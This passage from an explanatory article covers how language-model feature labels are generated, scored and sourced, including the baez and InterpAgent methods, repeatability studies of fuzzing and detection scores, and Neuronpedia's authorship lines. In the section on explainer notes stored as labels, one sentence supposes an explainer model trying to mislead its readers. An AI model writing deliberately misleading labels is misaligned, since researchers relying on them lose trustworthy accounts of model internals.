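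A less encouraging test appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, in May 2026. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* introduces baez, a method that uses the verbalizer differently. It takes the five texts on which a feature is most active and cuts each one at the token where the feature is most active. The verbalizer describes the model's whole activation at that token, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns the five descriptions into a label. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote labels in the usual way, from the five texts.

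The author tested both methods on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. Each test mixed the texts ranked 6th to 15th by the feature's activation with texts from other features. Both methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. On a third test, which compares numerical representations of the label and the texts, about 40% of the labels from each method were closer to the other features' texts than to the feature's own.

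Feature 62551 is an example of what went wrong. The three texts that activate it most strongly are about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand site. The fourth seems to come from a honey shop, the seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. The usual method produced a label about Redbubble, and baez produced "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns", but neither label fits the text about the bandit.

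The author concluded that the labelling methods or the tests were "somewhat broken", called baez a terrible method, and blamed the decision to label from the top five texts and test on the next ten. The author also argued that a verbalizer describes what the model is computing, which may not resemble the input, so tests based on activating texts may not suit its labels. The author proposed sorting features first, then using labels that take little compute for features that plainly concern the input or the output, a stronger explainer for mixed cases, and people for the obscure ones. Nobody had tested this scheme when the post appeared.

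The result is weak evidence about which method is better, since the usual one failed too. It also doesn't show that the usual method fails in general, because Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.73 from only ten examples, on another model with another SAE. The five-text sample, this particular SAE and the choice of test texts could each explain the difference, and 40 features are too few to separate their effects.

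### Agents that revise their own labels

In all these methods, the explainer writes its label once and doesn't revise it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's response to them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, a system built around that idea.

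The agent starts with a proposed label and writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs all 24 through the model and records the feature's measured activations. It then rates the label on seven measures, looks at the weakest and proposes a revision. If two quite different labels remain about equally good, it reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

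The agent's testing supplies the near misses that the standard packet lacks. One feature was first labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", which didn't mention that the texts were in French. After testing, the agent's best label was "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts".

The overall figures are less persuasive than that example. A revised label beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original competed against up to four rounds of revision. If each round adds one candidate and all five are equally good, a revision will win 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won more often than the label from any single round (39% against at most 18% in the larger of its two runs). The loop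 clearly fixes some labels, but these win rates don't show that it improves the typical one.

InterpAgent's records may be its more useful contribution. For each candidate label, it logs the test texts, activations and scores, so a reader can see which labels it rejected and why.

### What a record has to keep

Few labels come with anything like that log. The blank card in the previous section has room for the text searched, the output tokens and the explainer's version. To let someone else reproduce or question a label, it would also need these details:

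- The rule for choosing examples (strongest, random or banded), their number and length, and the random seed.
- The way the prompt marked active tokens, the threshold for marking one, and whether it included activation values.
- The prompt's exact wording, including its worked examples. In May 2025 the recipe Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* began telling the explainer to leave out phrases like "phrases related to", so even a label's style can come from the instructions.
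- The explainer's settings, including any reduction in numerical precision. Paulo and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B at four bits for most of their comparisons.
- For a verbalizer, its version, the layer it was trained on, and which part of its text became the label. One variant of baez keeps only the last paragraph of each description.
- The number of candidate labels and the rule for picking one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the research group Transluce wrote several labels for each neuron and published the one with the best score. A score that helped to select a label is no longer an independent test of it.

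## How is a label scored, and does the score hold when the test is repeated?

A label's score usually measures how well a scorer can predict where the feature is active from the label alone. Researchers use several scores, which differ in scale and in the result expected from guessing, so a score on a card is hard to interpret without the name of the test. When researchers repeat a test, the average over many features can stay almost the same while the scores of individual features change a lot.

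### Five scores

| Score | What the test does | Range | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Correlates predicted and actual values, token by token | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Asks whether the feature is active anywhere in a text | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Asks whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Embedding | Ranks texts by their numerical similarity to the label | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
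| Purity | Checks whether the texts with the highest values express the label | 0 to 1 | Varies |

For simulation, the test OpenAI used on its first neuron labels, the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values p and the actual values a:

r = cov(p, a) / (s_p s_a)

Here cov is the covariance, and s_p and s_a are the standard deviations. Suppose the actual values on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 8 and 0 get a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 8, 0 and 0 get −0.33, although the predicted peak is only one token early.

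Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should instead work as a yes-or-no classifier, because an SAE feature is off on almost all text and the main thing to predict is when it is on. Detection applies this classifier to whole texts, and fuzzing applies it to marked tokens. Researchers report either the share of correct answers or the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. The two figures are equal if the scorer answers only yes or no and the test has equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

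For the embedding score, a small model converts the label and each text into vectors, and the AUC measures how well similarity to the label separates active from inactive texts. Paulo and colleagues put its cost at about $50 for 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection using Llama 3.1 70B. They also tried a surprisal score, which measures how much a label helps a language model predict the active texts.

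*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction with its purity score. A model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the label, and the test drops the 1s as ambiguous. The test then ranks the remaining texts by the feature's actual value, from highest to lowest. For each text that expresses the label, it calculates what share of the texts up to and including that one express the label. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of five texts express the label, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and purity is 0.83.

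Ordering a long list of texts at random would give a purity close to the share of texts that express the label. The chance score is therefore about 0.5 if half the texts express the label and about 0.1 if a tenth do. Readers need to know that share to tell whether a purity of 0.4 is good.

The average score of 45 out of 100 on Neuronpedia's page for feature 8125 has the same problem, since it would be worse than guessing on a detection test but well above chance as a simulation correlation.

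A single label can also score very differently on different tests. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to recognise a marked "is" as the right kind of word, but for detection the label didn't help it pick out the active texts, because most sentences contain such a verb. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of each address was active.

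### How easy negatives raise a detection score

A detection score depends heavily on which inactive texts, or negatives, the test uses. Suppose a feature is active on the word "seal" only when the word means the animal. One explainer labels the feature "the word 'seal'", and another labels it "seals, the animals". The results below are invented and assume ten active and ten inactive texts per test.

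| | "the word 'seal'" | "seals, the animals" |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts accepted | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Random texts rejected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Score with random negatives** | **0.95** | **0.95** |
| Texts about wax seals and sealed jars rejected | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **Score with these negatives** | **0.55** | **0.90** |

Ten random texts will hardly ever include the word "seal", so the first test can't distinguish between the labels. Paulo and colleagues, who used random negatives, acknowledge that such texts can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in some contexts. They suggest that choosing negatives from texts that activate features with similar directions might help.

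Testing with equal numbers of active and inactive texts also fails to reflect how rare most features are. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of texts, and its label leads a scorer to accept 90% of those texts and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 texts, the scorer would accept 90 active ones and 999 inactive ones, so about 92% of the accepted texts would be inactive. Yet a test with ten random inactive texts would produce no false alarms about nine times in ten, and the label would typically score around 0.95.

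### Testing a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern. To separate the two, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests features without labels. An evaluator sees five 32-token texts, four that activate the feature and one "intruder" that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. The active tokens are marked in the four texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

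Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% when the examples came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. So people can see a pattern in most of these features without anyone describing it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. In a smaller comparison on 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. A strong model is therefore a fair substitute for a person on this task, although the comparison used only two people, both of whom designed the test. A weak model is not a fair substitute, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time and its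 accuracy correlated at 0.52 with the human results.

They also found that human intruder accuracy correlated at 0.77 with the fuzzing scores of machine-written labels and at 0.48 with their detection scores. In the earlier study by Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well 81 labels fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the embedding score. Of the label scores, fuzzing has agreed most closely with people, though it may have an advantage in the intruder comparison because both tasks involve marked tokens.

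A version of the test that takes less compute replaces the evaluator with a small embedding model and checks whether the texts that activate a feature are more similar to each other than to texts that don't. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human intruder accuracy, which rose to 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model on features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection.

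These tests of the features are useful as a first filter, because an explainer has little basis for a label if nobody can tell a feature's active texts from the rest. None of the tests can establish whether a particular label is right.

### Repeating the whole procedure

A score can agree with people's judgments and still change when the test is repeated. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by labelling and scoring the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They always used Gemini Flash as the scorer, and the scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

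In the standard procedure, the explainer saw the ten texts with the feature's highest values. The experiments varied four things:

- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile, from C4 (another collection of web text), from Wikipedia or from code on GitHub.
- **Draw:** the ten texts were a random selection from the feature's 100 strongest, and this was done five times.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
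- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

The first measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

The within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes between repeats. The invented scores below are for two sets of three features, with each feature tested on two draws.

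| Feature | Set 1, draw 1 | Set 1, draw 2 | Set 2, draw 1 | Set 2, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Every score changes by 0.10, so the within-feature variance is 0.005 in both sets. In set 1, the features' scores are far apart, the estimated between-feature variance is 0.0375, and the ICC is 0.0375/0.0425, or 0.88. In set 2, the scores are so close together that the changes could account for all the differences between features, and the ICC is 0. A low ICC can therefore mean that scores change a lot when the test is repeated or that the features all have similar scores. Van der Ben and colleagues generally treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good.

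The second measure concerns people who want only the best-scoring features. Take the top k features from each of two runs, and call these sets A and B. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If there are N features, two random selections of k features would have an overlap of about k/(2N − k). Dividing the actual overlap by this figure gives the lift, so a lift of 1 is no better than chance. With 250 features and a top ten, the chance overlap is 10/490, or 0.020. Two top tens that share two features have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11, and a lift of 5.4. If they share only one, the lift is still 2.6.

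### What changed and what didn't

These are the ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found:

| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
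| | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Simulation and detection scores changed little when a label was reworded, which is reassuring because the meaning stayed the same. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the scores look more stable than they are, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar results for both scores. Detection scores were also fairly stable when the explainer changed.

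Drawing new examples disrupted the scores far more. No score reached an ICC of 0.35 on either model, and the ICCs for simulation and purity were slightly below zero. A true share of variance can't be negative, but its estimate can be when repeated scores for the same feature differ at least as much as scores for different features.

Changes in the label don't explain why the simulation score varies between draws. For feature 2208 on Pythia, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variables. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that repeated runs produce similar labels therefore can't replace repeating the test.

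The lifts for the top ten features on Pythia show what this means for someone choosing features to study:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.68 | 4.34 | 2.81 | 3.85 |
| Draw | 0.82 | 2.09 | 6.19 | 1.68 |
| Explainer | 12.15 | 2.56 | 8.58 | 20.83 |
| Paraphrase | 28.22 | 42.87 | 9.25 | 42.87 |

A lift of about 43 means two top tens share roughly nine features, so the detection lift of 2.09 across draws means they share fewer than one on average. This does not show up in the mean detection score, which stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. Mean simulation scores were also fairly close across the four corpora, from 0.57 to 0.71, even though the overlap between top tens was below chance.

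When the explainer changes, detection scores have an ICC of 0.747 on Pythia, but the two top-ten lists share only about one feature. Ties are a likely reason. Detection uses yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten inactive texts, so its scores move in steps of 0.05. Many features probably share the top few scores, which would make the selection of the top ten close to arbitrary.

Disagreement between corpora is harder to interpret than disagreement between draws, because a feature may really do different things in code and in encyclopedia articles. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the ICC is poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so differences in the type of text can't be the whole explanation.

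A steady score across corpora can also mislead, because the labels may differ. For feature 63699 on Apertus, the explainer's label from the Pile was about headings, the one from C4 was about physical properties, the one from Wikipedia was about attributed statements, and the one from GitHub was about assembly code. All four simulation scores were between 0.68 and 0.82. Each label may fit its own corpus, but a reader who saw only one label and its score would have a poor idea of the feature.

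### Is fuzzing the worst score or the best?

Fuzzing's ICC is below 0.5 in every condition, and Van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable in all of them. It still has the highest ICC of the four scores when the draw changes, at 0.349 on Pythia and 0.162 on Apertus, and the highest lift. The draw is also the part of the procedure that can most easily change without anyone noticing.

Fuzzing barely worked in these experiments, with a mean score on Pythia between 0.53 and 0.57, far below the median of 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues got. If most labels hardly beat guessing, there is little real difference between features for a second test to reproduce. This and fuzzing's good agreement with people elsewhere suggest that the low ICCs partly reflect this setup. I would still use fuzzing, but not on its own.

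### Why averages repeat better than individual scores

If errors on different features are independent, they largely cancel in an average, so an error of 0.10 on each feature becomes about 0.003 in the average of 1,000 features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, using the autointerp test from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two such averages would be enough to count as real.

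This doesn't contradict van der Ben and colleagues, because an average can stay almost the same across repeats while individual features change rank. A repeatable average may still be a poor way to compare SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, the variants couldn't be reliably distinguished by their autointerp scores.

Van der Ben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about SAE designs. They divided the variation in scores among corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the choice between three SAE designs for 2%. Design's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus. If two papers report different average scores for two designs, the gap could easily come from differences in test setup.

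### How far the result reaches

Some of the instability probably comes from small tests. Suppose a scorer using a given label would be right on 75% of texts in the long run. With 20 texts, the standard error of the score is about 0.10, so scores of 0.65 and 0.85 would both be unsurprising. With the 200 texts per feature that Paulo and colleagues used, the standard error is about 0.03.

The corpus was also small. It had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. In the corpus experiment on Pythia, 258 features were active on at least one text from the Pile, but only 143 were active on ten or more. If the features in the draw experiment were similar, close to half of them would have had fewer than 100 active texts to draw from.

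With about 240 features, independent random draws should give mean simulation scores within a few hundredths of each other, but the five draws on Pythia gave means of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. The means on Apertus were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the same draws scored high or low on both models. Something seems to have moved most features' scores together, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list. Such a shift lowers simulation's ICC for draws, which counts it as within-feature variance. It can't explain the low lift, though, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

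The other problem is that the simulation prompt has the simulator give one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for each token. If the experiments used the prompt as printed, each score is a correlation over only a few texts and would be much noisier than an ordinary simulation score.

Van der Ben and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used one scorer, one layer per model, and between 100 and 267 features per condition. They tested reliability (whether a score repeats) but not validity (whether it measures how well a label describes a feature), so a score that repeats perfectly could still be a poor guide to the label's quality. Chanin checked some other SAE tests against artificial data with known features, but could not check autointerp this way because the data contains no text to label.

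The exact ICCs may therefore differ in a larger test with another scorer. A stable average should still be weak evidence that individual features' scores are stable, so someone has to repeat the test to find out.

### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check. A researcher picks one part of the procedure, by default the draw of examples, and repeats the labelling and scoring several times, changing only that part. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top features is at least 2. In their experiment, five draws on Pythia took 5,970 calls to a language model, or about 25 per feature, so the check is practical for a sample of a few hundred features but would take many more calls for a whole dictionary.

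The lift threshold is lenient for short lists. In the earlier example with 250 features, two top tens that shared a single feature had a lift of 2.6, which would pass. A researcher who plans to study the top ten would do better to count how many features appear in both lists.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five fields:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, size and kind of text |
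| Sampling | The number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | The number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | The model's name and version |
| Stability | At least one measure, either the ICC or the lift |

The list leaves out the scorer, probably because the experiments never varied it. It also leaves out the negatives, which determined whether the score in the "seal" example was 0.95 or 0.55. The blank card has space to record both.

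### One score on one card

Nobody can calculate an ICC from a single feature, but the ICC for a sample of features from the same SAE shows how seriously to take each score. If the mean score is m and one feature scores s, a standard estimate of what that feature would average over many repeats is

m + ICC × (s − m)

If a feature has a detection score of 0.75 and the mean is 0.62, the draw ICC of 0.178 from Pythia gives an estimate of 0.64, so most of the feature's apparent advantage over the mean would disappear when the test is repeated. With an ICC of 0.846, the estimate would be 0.73.

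Averaging over several draws helps. The ICC of an average of n draws is

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

If the ICC for one draw is 0.178, averaging five draws raises it to 0.52, just over the threshold, and averaging 14 draws raises it to 0.75. If the ICC for one draw is about zero, as it was for simulation, no number of draws will make the average informative about individual features.

A card with only "score: 0.75" omits all of this. A more useful entry, with invented numbers, would be "detection 0.66, mean of five draws (0.55 to 0.75); ten active and ten random texts per draw from the Pile; scorer Gemini Flash; chance 0.5; ICC for one draw 0.18, from 239 features of this SAE". A reader could see from this that the label probably does better than chance, and that a neighbouring feature with a score of 0.70 may not have a better label.

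## How can a reader tell where a label came from?

Only some labels on Neuronpedia have a score, so readers often have to judge a label by its origin and the evidence beside it. The site usually names the model that wrote the label and the recipe it followed. It doesn't show when the model wrote the label, which examples the model saw, or whether anyone has read the label since. People who copy a label into other work may also leave out the names of the model and recipe.

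### The line under a label

Neuronpedia's page for feature 25847 of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, has a single label: mentions of "people" in various contexts. The line below it is "oai_token-act-pair · gpt-4o-mini", followed by "Triggered by @bot". "oai_token-act-pair" is the recipe, and "gpt-4o-mini" is the explainer, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Neuronpedia's guide to its feature pages doesn't define "Triggered by". The closest thing to a definition is in Neuronpedia's file format for attribution graphs, which describes a graph's creator as whoever "triggered the generation of this specific graph", not necessarily whoever wrote the code. The phrase probably has the same meaning on feature pages and names the account that asked for the label, because the page for feature 25847 has a form where a visitor can choose a recipe and an explainer and press "Generate". The account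 @bot is presumably the site's own.

The phrase is easiest to misread when the account belongs to a person. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 119906 of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, one label begins "Explanatory or instructional text". The line below it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer but ends with a user's name, so a reader could easily mistake that user for the label's author. The user probably read Claude's answer, but the page doesn't show whether they agreed with it.

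Labels that users supply have a different line, "Explanation Uploaded by User". Neuronpedia's page for neuron 2440 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small has two such labels. One describes instruction text for websites, such as "keep your comments smart and civil", and the other describes words related to digital content. Neither has a name, a date or a recipe. The line would be the same if a user uploaded a label that a language model wrote.

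According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site may publicly credit a contributor's username. Contributors can change their usernames at any time or ask the site to delete their data, so a reader may not be able to trace a credited username to a person.

Few of Neuronpedia's labels were written by people. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports more than 50 million explanations on the site. Users had submitted just over 10,000, about one in 5,000, through an earlier game in which people labelled neurons. Language models scored half of those higher than GPT-4's labels. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also mentions 8.6 million neurons "with explanations from community researchers", but at that scale, models almost certainly wrote the explanations that the researchers contributed.

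### Asking, writing and checking

A label can involve one party who asks for it, another who writes it and a third who checks it. The lines under Neuronpedia's labels cover the first two unevenly:

| Line under the label | Who asked for it | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair · gpt-4o-mini, Triggered by @bot | Probably the site | GPT-4o mini |
| eleuther_acts_top20 · claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, Triggered by a named user | That user | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
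| np_acts-logits-general · gemini-2.5-flash-lite | Not shown | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Explanation Uploaded by User | Not shown | Probably the user |
| unknown · unknown | Not shown | Not shown |

None of these lines has space to name a person who checked the label. A missing "Triggered by" isn't evidence that a person wrote the label, since many labels without it list a language model as the explainer.

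Neuronpedia keeps a separate page for each automated scoring method, including eleuther_fuzz, a version of the fuzzing test from EleutherAI. For a label with a fuzzing score, a reader can therefore look up where both the wording and the score came from. Both may come from language models.

Dates are harder to find. The name claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 includes the date of that model version, so the label can't be older than February 2025, but it could be much newer. The name gpt-4o-mini includes no date. Neuronpedia also offers each feature's data as a machine-readable file, and a reader who needs a date can check there.

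### What the recipe pages add

Each recipe has a page of its own, with an author, settings and usually a link to code:

| Recipe | Author | Settings | Code link |
|---|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | OpenAI | Default prompts, with tokens paired with activation values | The whole repository |
| np_token-act-pair-logits | OpenAI | As above, plus promoted tokens and a request for shorter labels | The whole repository |
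| np_max-act-logits | Neuronpedia | 24 tokens around the highest activation, and ten promoted tokens | Particular lines in a fixed version |
| np_acts-logits-general | Neuronpedia | The same, word for word | A particular line in a fixed version |
| unknown | Unknown | Blank | None |

Neuronpedia's author field names whoever gets credit for the labeling method. It lists OpenAI as the author of np_token-act-pair-logits, although Johnny Lin, the site's main developer, made it by modifying OpenAI's method. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, generated all the labels on that page, so OpenAI had no part in writing them.

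The code link for np_acts-logits-general leads to one line in a saved version of the code, so a reader can find the prompt even if Lin has since changed it. The link on Neuronpedia's page for oai_token-act-pair leads to the whole repository, and the settings refer to "Default prompts from the main branch". Developers keep updating that branch, so the prompt that produced an old label may no longer be there.

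The settings alone don't identify a prompt. They are identical for np_max-act-logits and np_acts-logits-general, but the first relies on hints and worked examples, while the second gives a capable explainer more freedom. The settings omit two details of np_max-act-logits that Lin (2025) mentions in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. The explainer also receives a list of the tokens that come straight after the most active ones, and a program edits its answer before the site stores it, so the label on the page may differ from what the explainer wrote.

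The list of following tokens can change the meaning of a label. Lin describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled "citation numbers" under the older recipe. With np_max-act-logits, the label became "say 8", because "8" came next in every example. Under this recipe, the explainer should write "say" when it finds such a pattern. The label rests only on what came next in the example texts, since the tokens this feature promotes most have nothing to do with 8. A reader who didn't know this might think someone had measured the feature's effect and found that it makes the model output "8".

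New recipes also add labels to old features. In November 2025, Neuronpedia "refreshed" many of its Gemma Scope labels with a new general explainer, according to its *Fall Update*. The update's list includes the SAE that contains feature 4121, the "Explanation" feature from earlier, so that feature's second label probably dates from about then. The older labels can stay on the page. For example, the page for feature 118628 of the same SAE has GPT-4o mini's label about the term "JSON" and JSON parsing methods, with the newer label, "json data format", below it.

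If a paper cites a feature only by its number, later readers may therefore find a different label from the one its authors relied on. Quoting the label along with its recipe and explainer avoids this.

### Labels marked "unknown"

For some labels, even the recipe and the explainer are missing. Neuronpedia describes the "unknown" type as "likely imported externally", and its page for that type has no settings or code link. The labels listed there are from a dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the explainer is "unknown" for all of them.

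The labels look plausible. The label "noble titles" appears next to a text about a Count Johann Ludwig, "secretions" next to one about mucus, and "say ratio" next to "are in the ratio 11:". One text per feature is very little evidence, but a reader has no reason to reject these labels just because the importer left out their origin.

Many of the "Unknown" labels begin with "say", as labels from np_max-act-logits do, so a related prompt may have produced them. Other pipelines use the same convention, though, and a person could imitate it. A reader can safely conclude only that somebody probably made the labels elsewhere and uploaded them. "Unknown" doesn't mean that a person wrote them.

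To use such a label in a study, a researcher would have to either treat it as a new hypothesis and collect fresh examples, or generate a second label with a documented recipe. The second label would have a known origin, but if the two labels disagreed, that wouldn't show which was right.

### One recipe, two explainers

A complete authorship line doesn't settle such disagreements either. Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 1536 of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, both from oai_token-act-pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "explanations or reasons given for events or situations", and GPT-4o mini wrote 'the term "explanation" in various contexts'.

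The labels sound alike but lead to different predictions, which anyone can check by entering two sentences in the site's test box. "The flight was late because of fog" gives a reason without using the word "explanation", so the feature should be active on it only if GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is right. "The word 'explanation' has eleven letters" uses the word but gives no reason, so the feature should be active on it only if GPT-4o mini's label is right.

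The promoted tokens aren't enough to choose between the labels. " explanation" ranks highest at 1.17, but " WHY" is at 1.06 and " why" at 0.98, which suggests the feature involves more than one word. The tokens are also evidence about the feature's effect, while the labels describe when it is active.

The labels for feature 21660 of another GPT-2 Small SAE differ more. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label is "mentions of a specific person named Card". GPT-4o mini's label is about the word "Card" and its variations, "likely in a gaming or entertainment context".

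Here the identity fields on the page help more than either explainer does. The SAE reads the activations at a point called blocks.0.hook_resid_pre, which is the input to the model's first layer. At that point, GPT-2 has only added together a vector for the token and a vector for its position:

x = e_token + p_position

No information from the surrounding words has reached x yet. At any given position, the feature must have the same value on " Card" whether the next word is "said" or "game", so it can't distinguish a person from a playing card. The reference to a gaming context can't describe what the feature detects either. The part of GPT-4o mini's label about the word itself could be right, and the top promoted tokens, " Card", "Card" and " Cards", fit it.

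GPT-3.5 Turbo may well have seen texts about someone called Card. If so, its label described those texts accurately but added something the feature can't represent. Feature 1536 comes from the next layer, where some context is available, so the same argument can't rule out the broader of its two labels.

The older explainer may be partly responsible for these differences, since *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site's launch post, called its automatic explanations from GPT-3.5 Turbo "not currently amazing". But the prompt may also have changed between the two runs, and the page doesn't record which examples each explainer saw.

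Newer explainers sometimes disagree too. For one feature of Gemma 2B, GPT-4o mini's label is about economic agreements, while the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are about place names. For another, the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are both about small and medium-sized businesses. On Neuronpedia's page for the first neuron in GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 Turbo's label is about personal names or locations, and GPT-5's is about an NBA player and repeated numerals. Both might be partly right, since this is a neuron and not an SAE feature.

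### When an explainer's notes became the label

A documented origin guarantees little about a label. For example, Neuronpedia's page for np_acts-logits-general has an entry for feature 262094 in a dictionary for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. The dictionary comes from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of one of the model's components from that component's input. Instead of a label, the site stored several hundred words of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's working notes.

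The notes list the tokens where the feature is most active: "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" four times, "time" twice, and "DIAG". The explainer then goes through the tokens that follow each of these and tries several patterns, such as a specific word plus an expected next element. It rejects one idea as too abstract, restates that the answer should be 3 to 20 words long, and breaks off at "Let's reconsider". It may have reached its output length limit before choosing an answer.

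The recipe, explainer and code for this label are all on record, but probably no one read the label before the site published it. A simple program that counted words would have caught the problem.

The notes preserve more evidence than an ordinary label, which would have been only a short phrase with no sign of how weak the evidence was. They show that four of the ten top tokens were "locked", all in the same phrase, so the explainer had less varied evidence than ten examples would suggest. The notes also describe the promoted tokens as too diverse to rely on.

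The same field also contains less dramatic failures, such as the labels "unclear", "gibberish/randomness" and "seemingly random tokens in running text" from np_token-act-pair-logits. These labels are honest and useful, but a program that counts labelled features would include them. The authorship line would be the same whether the explainer was honest or trying to mislead its readers.

### Labels in graphs

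Besides the feature pages, attribution graphs are one of the main places where people see labels. Lin made np_max-act-logits the default source of labels for layers 16 to 25 of one set of Gemma 2 2B transcoders, so these labels appear when a reader hovers over a feature in a graph. Uploaded graphs store the label in a plain text field called "clerp" and have no field for its author, so a reader can't tell from the graph whether a researcher wrote the label after reading fifty examples or a model wrote it from five.

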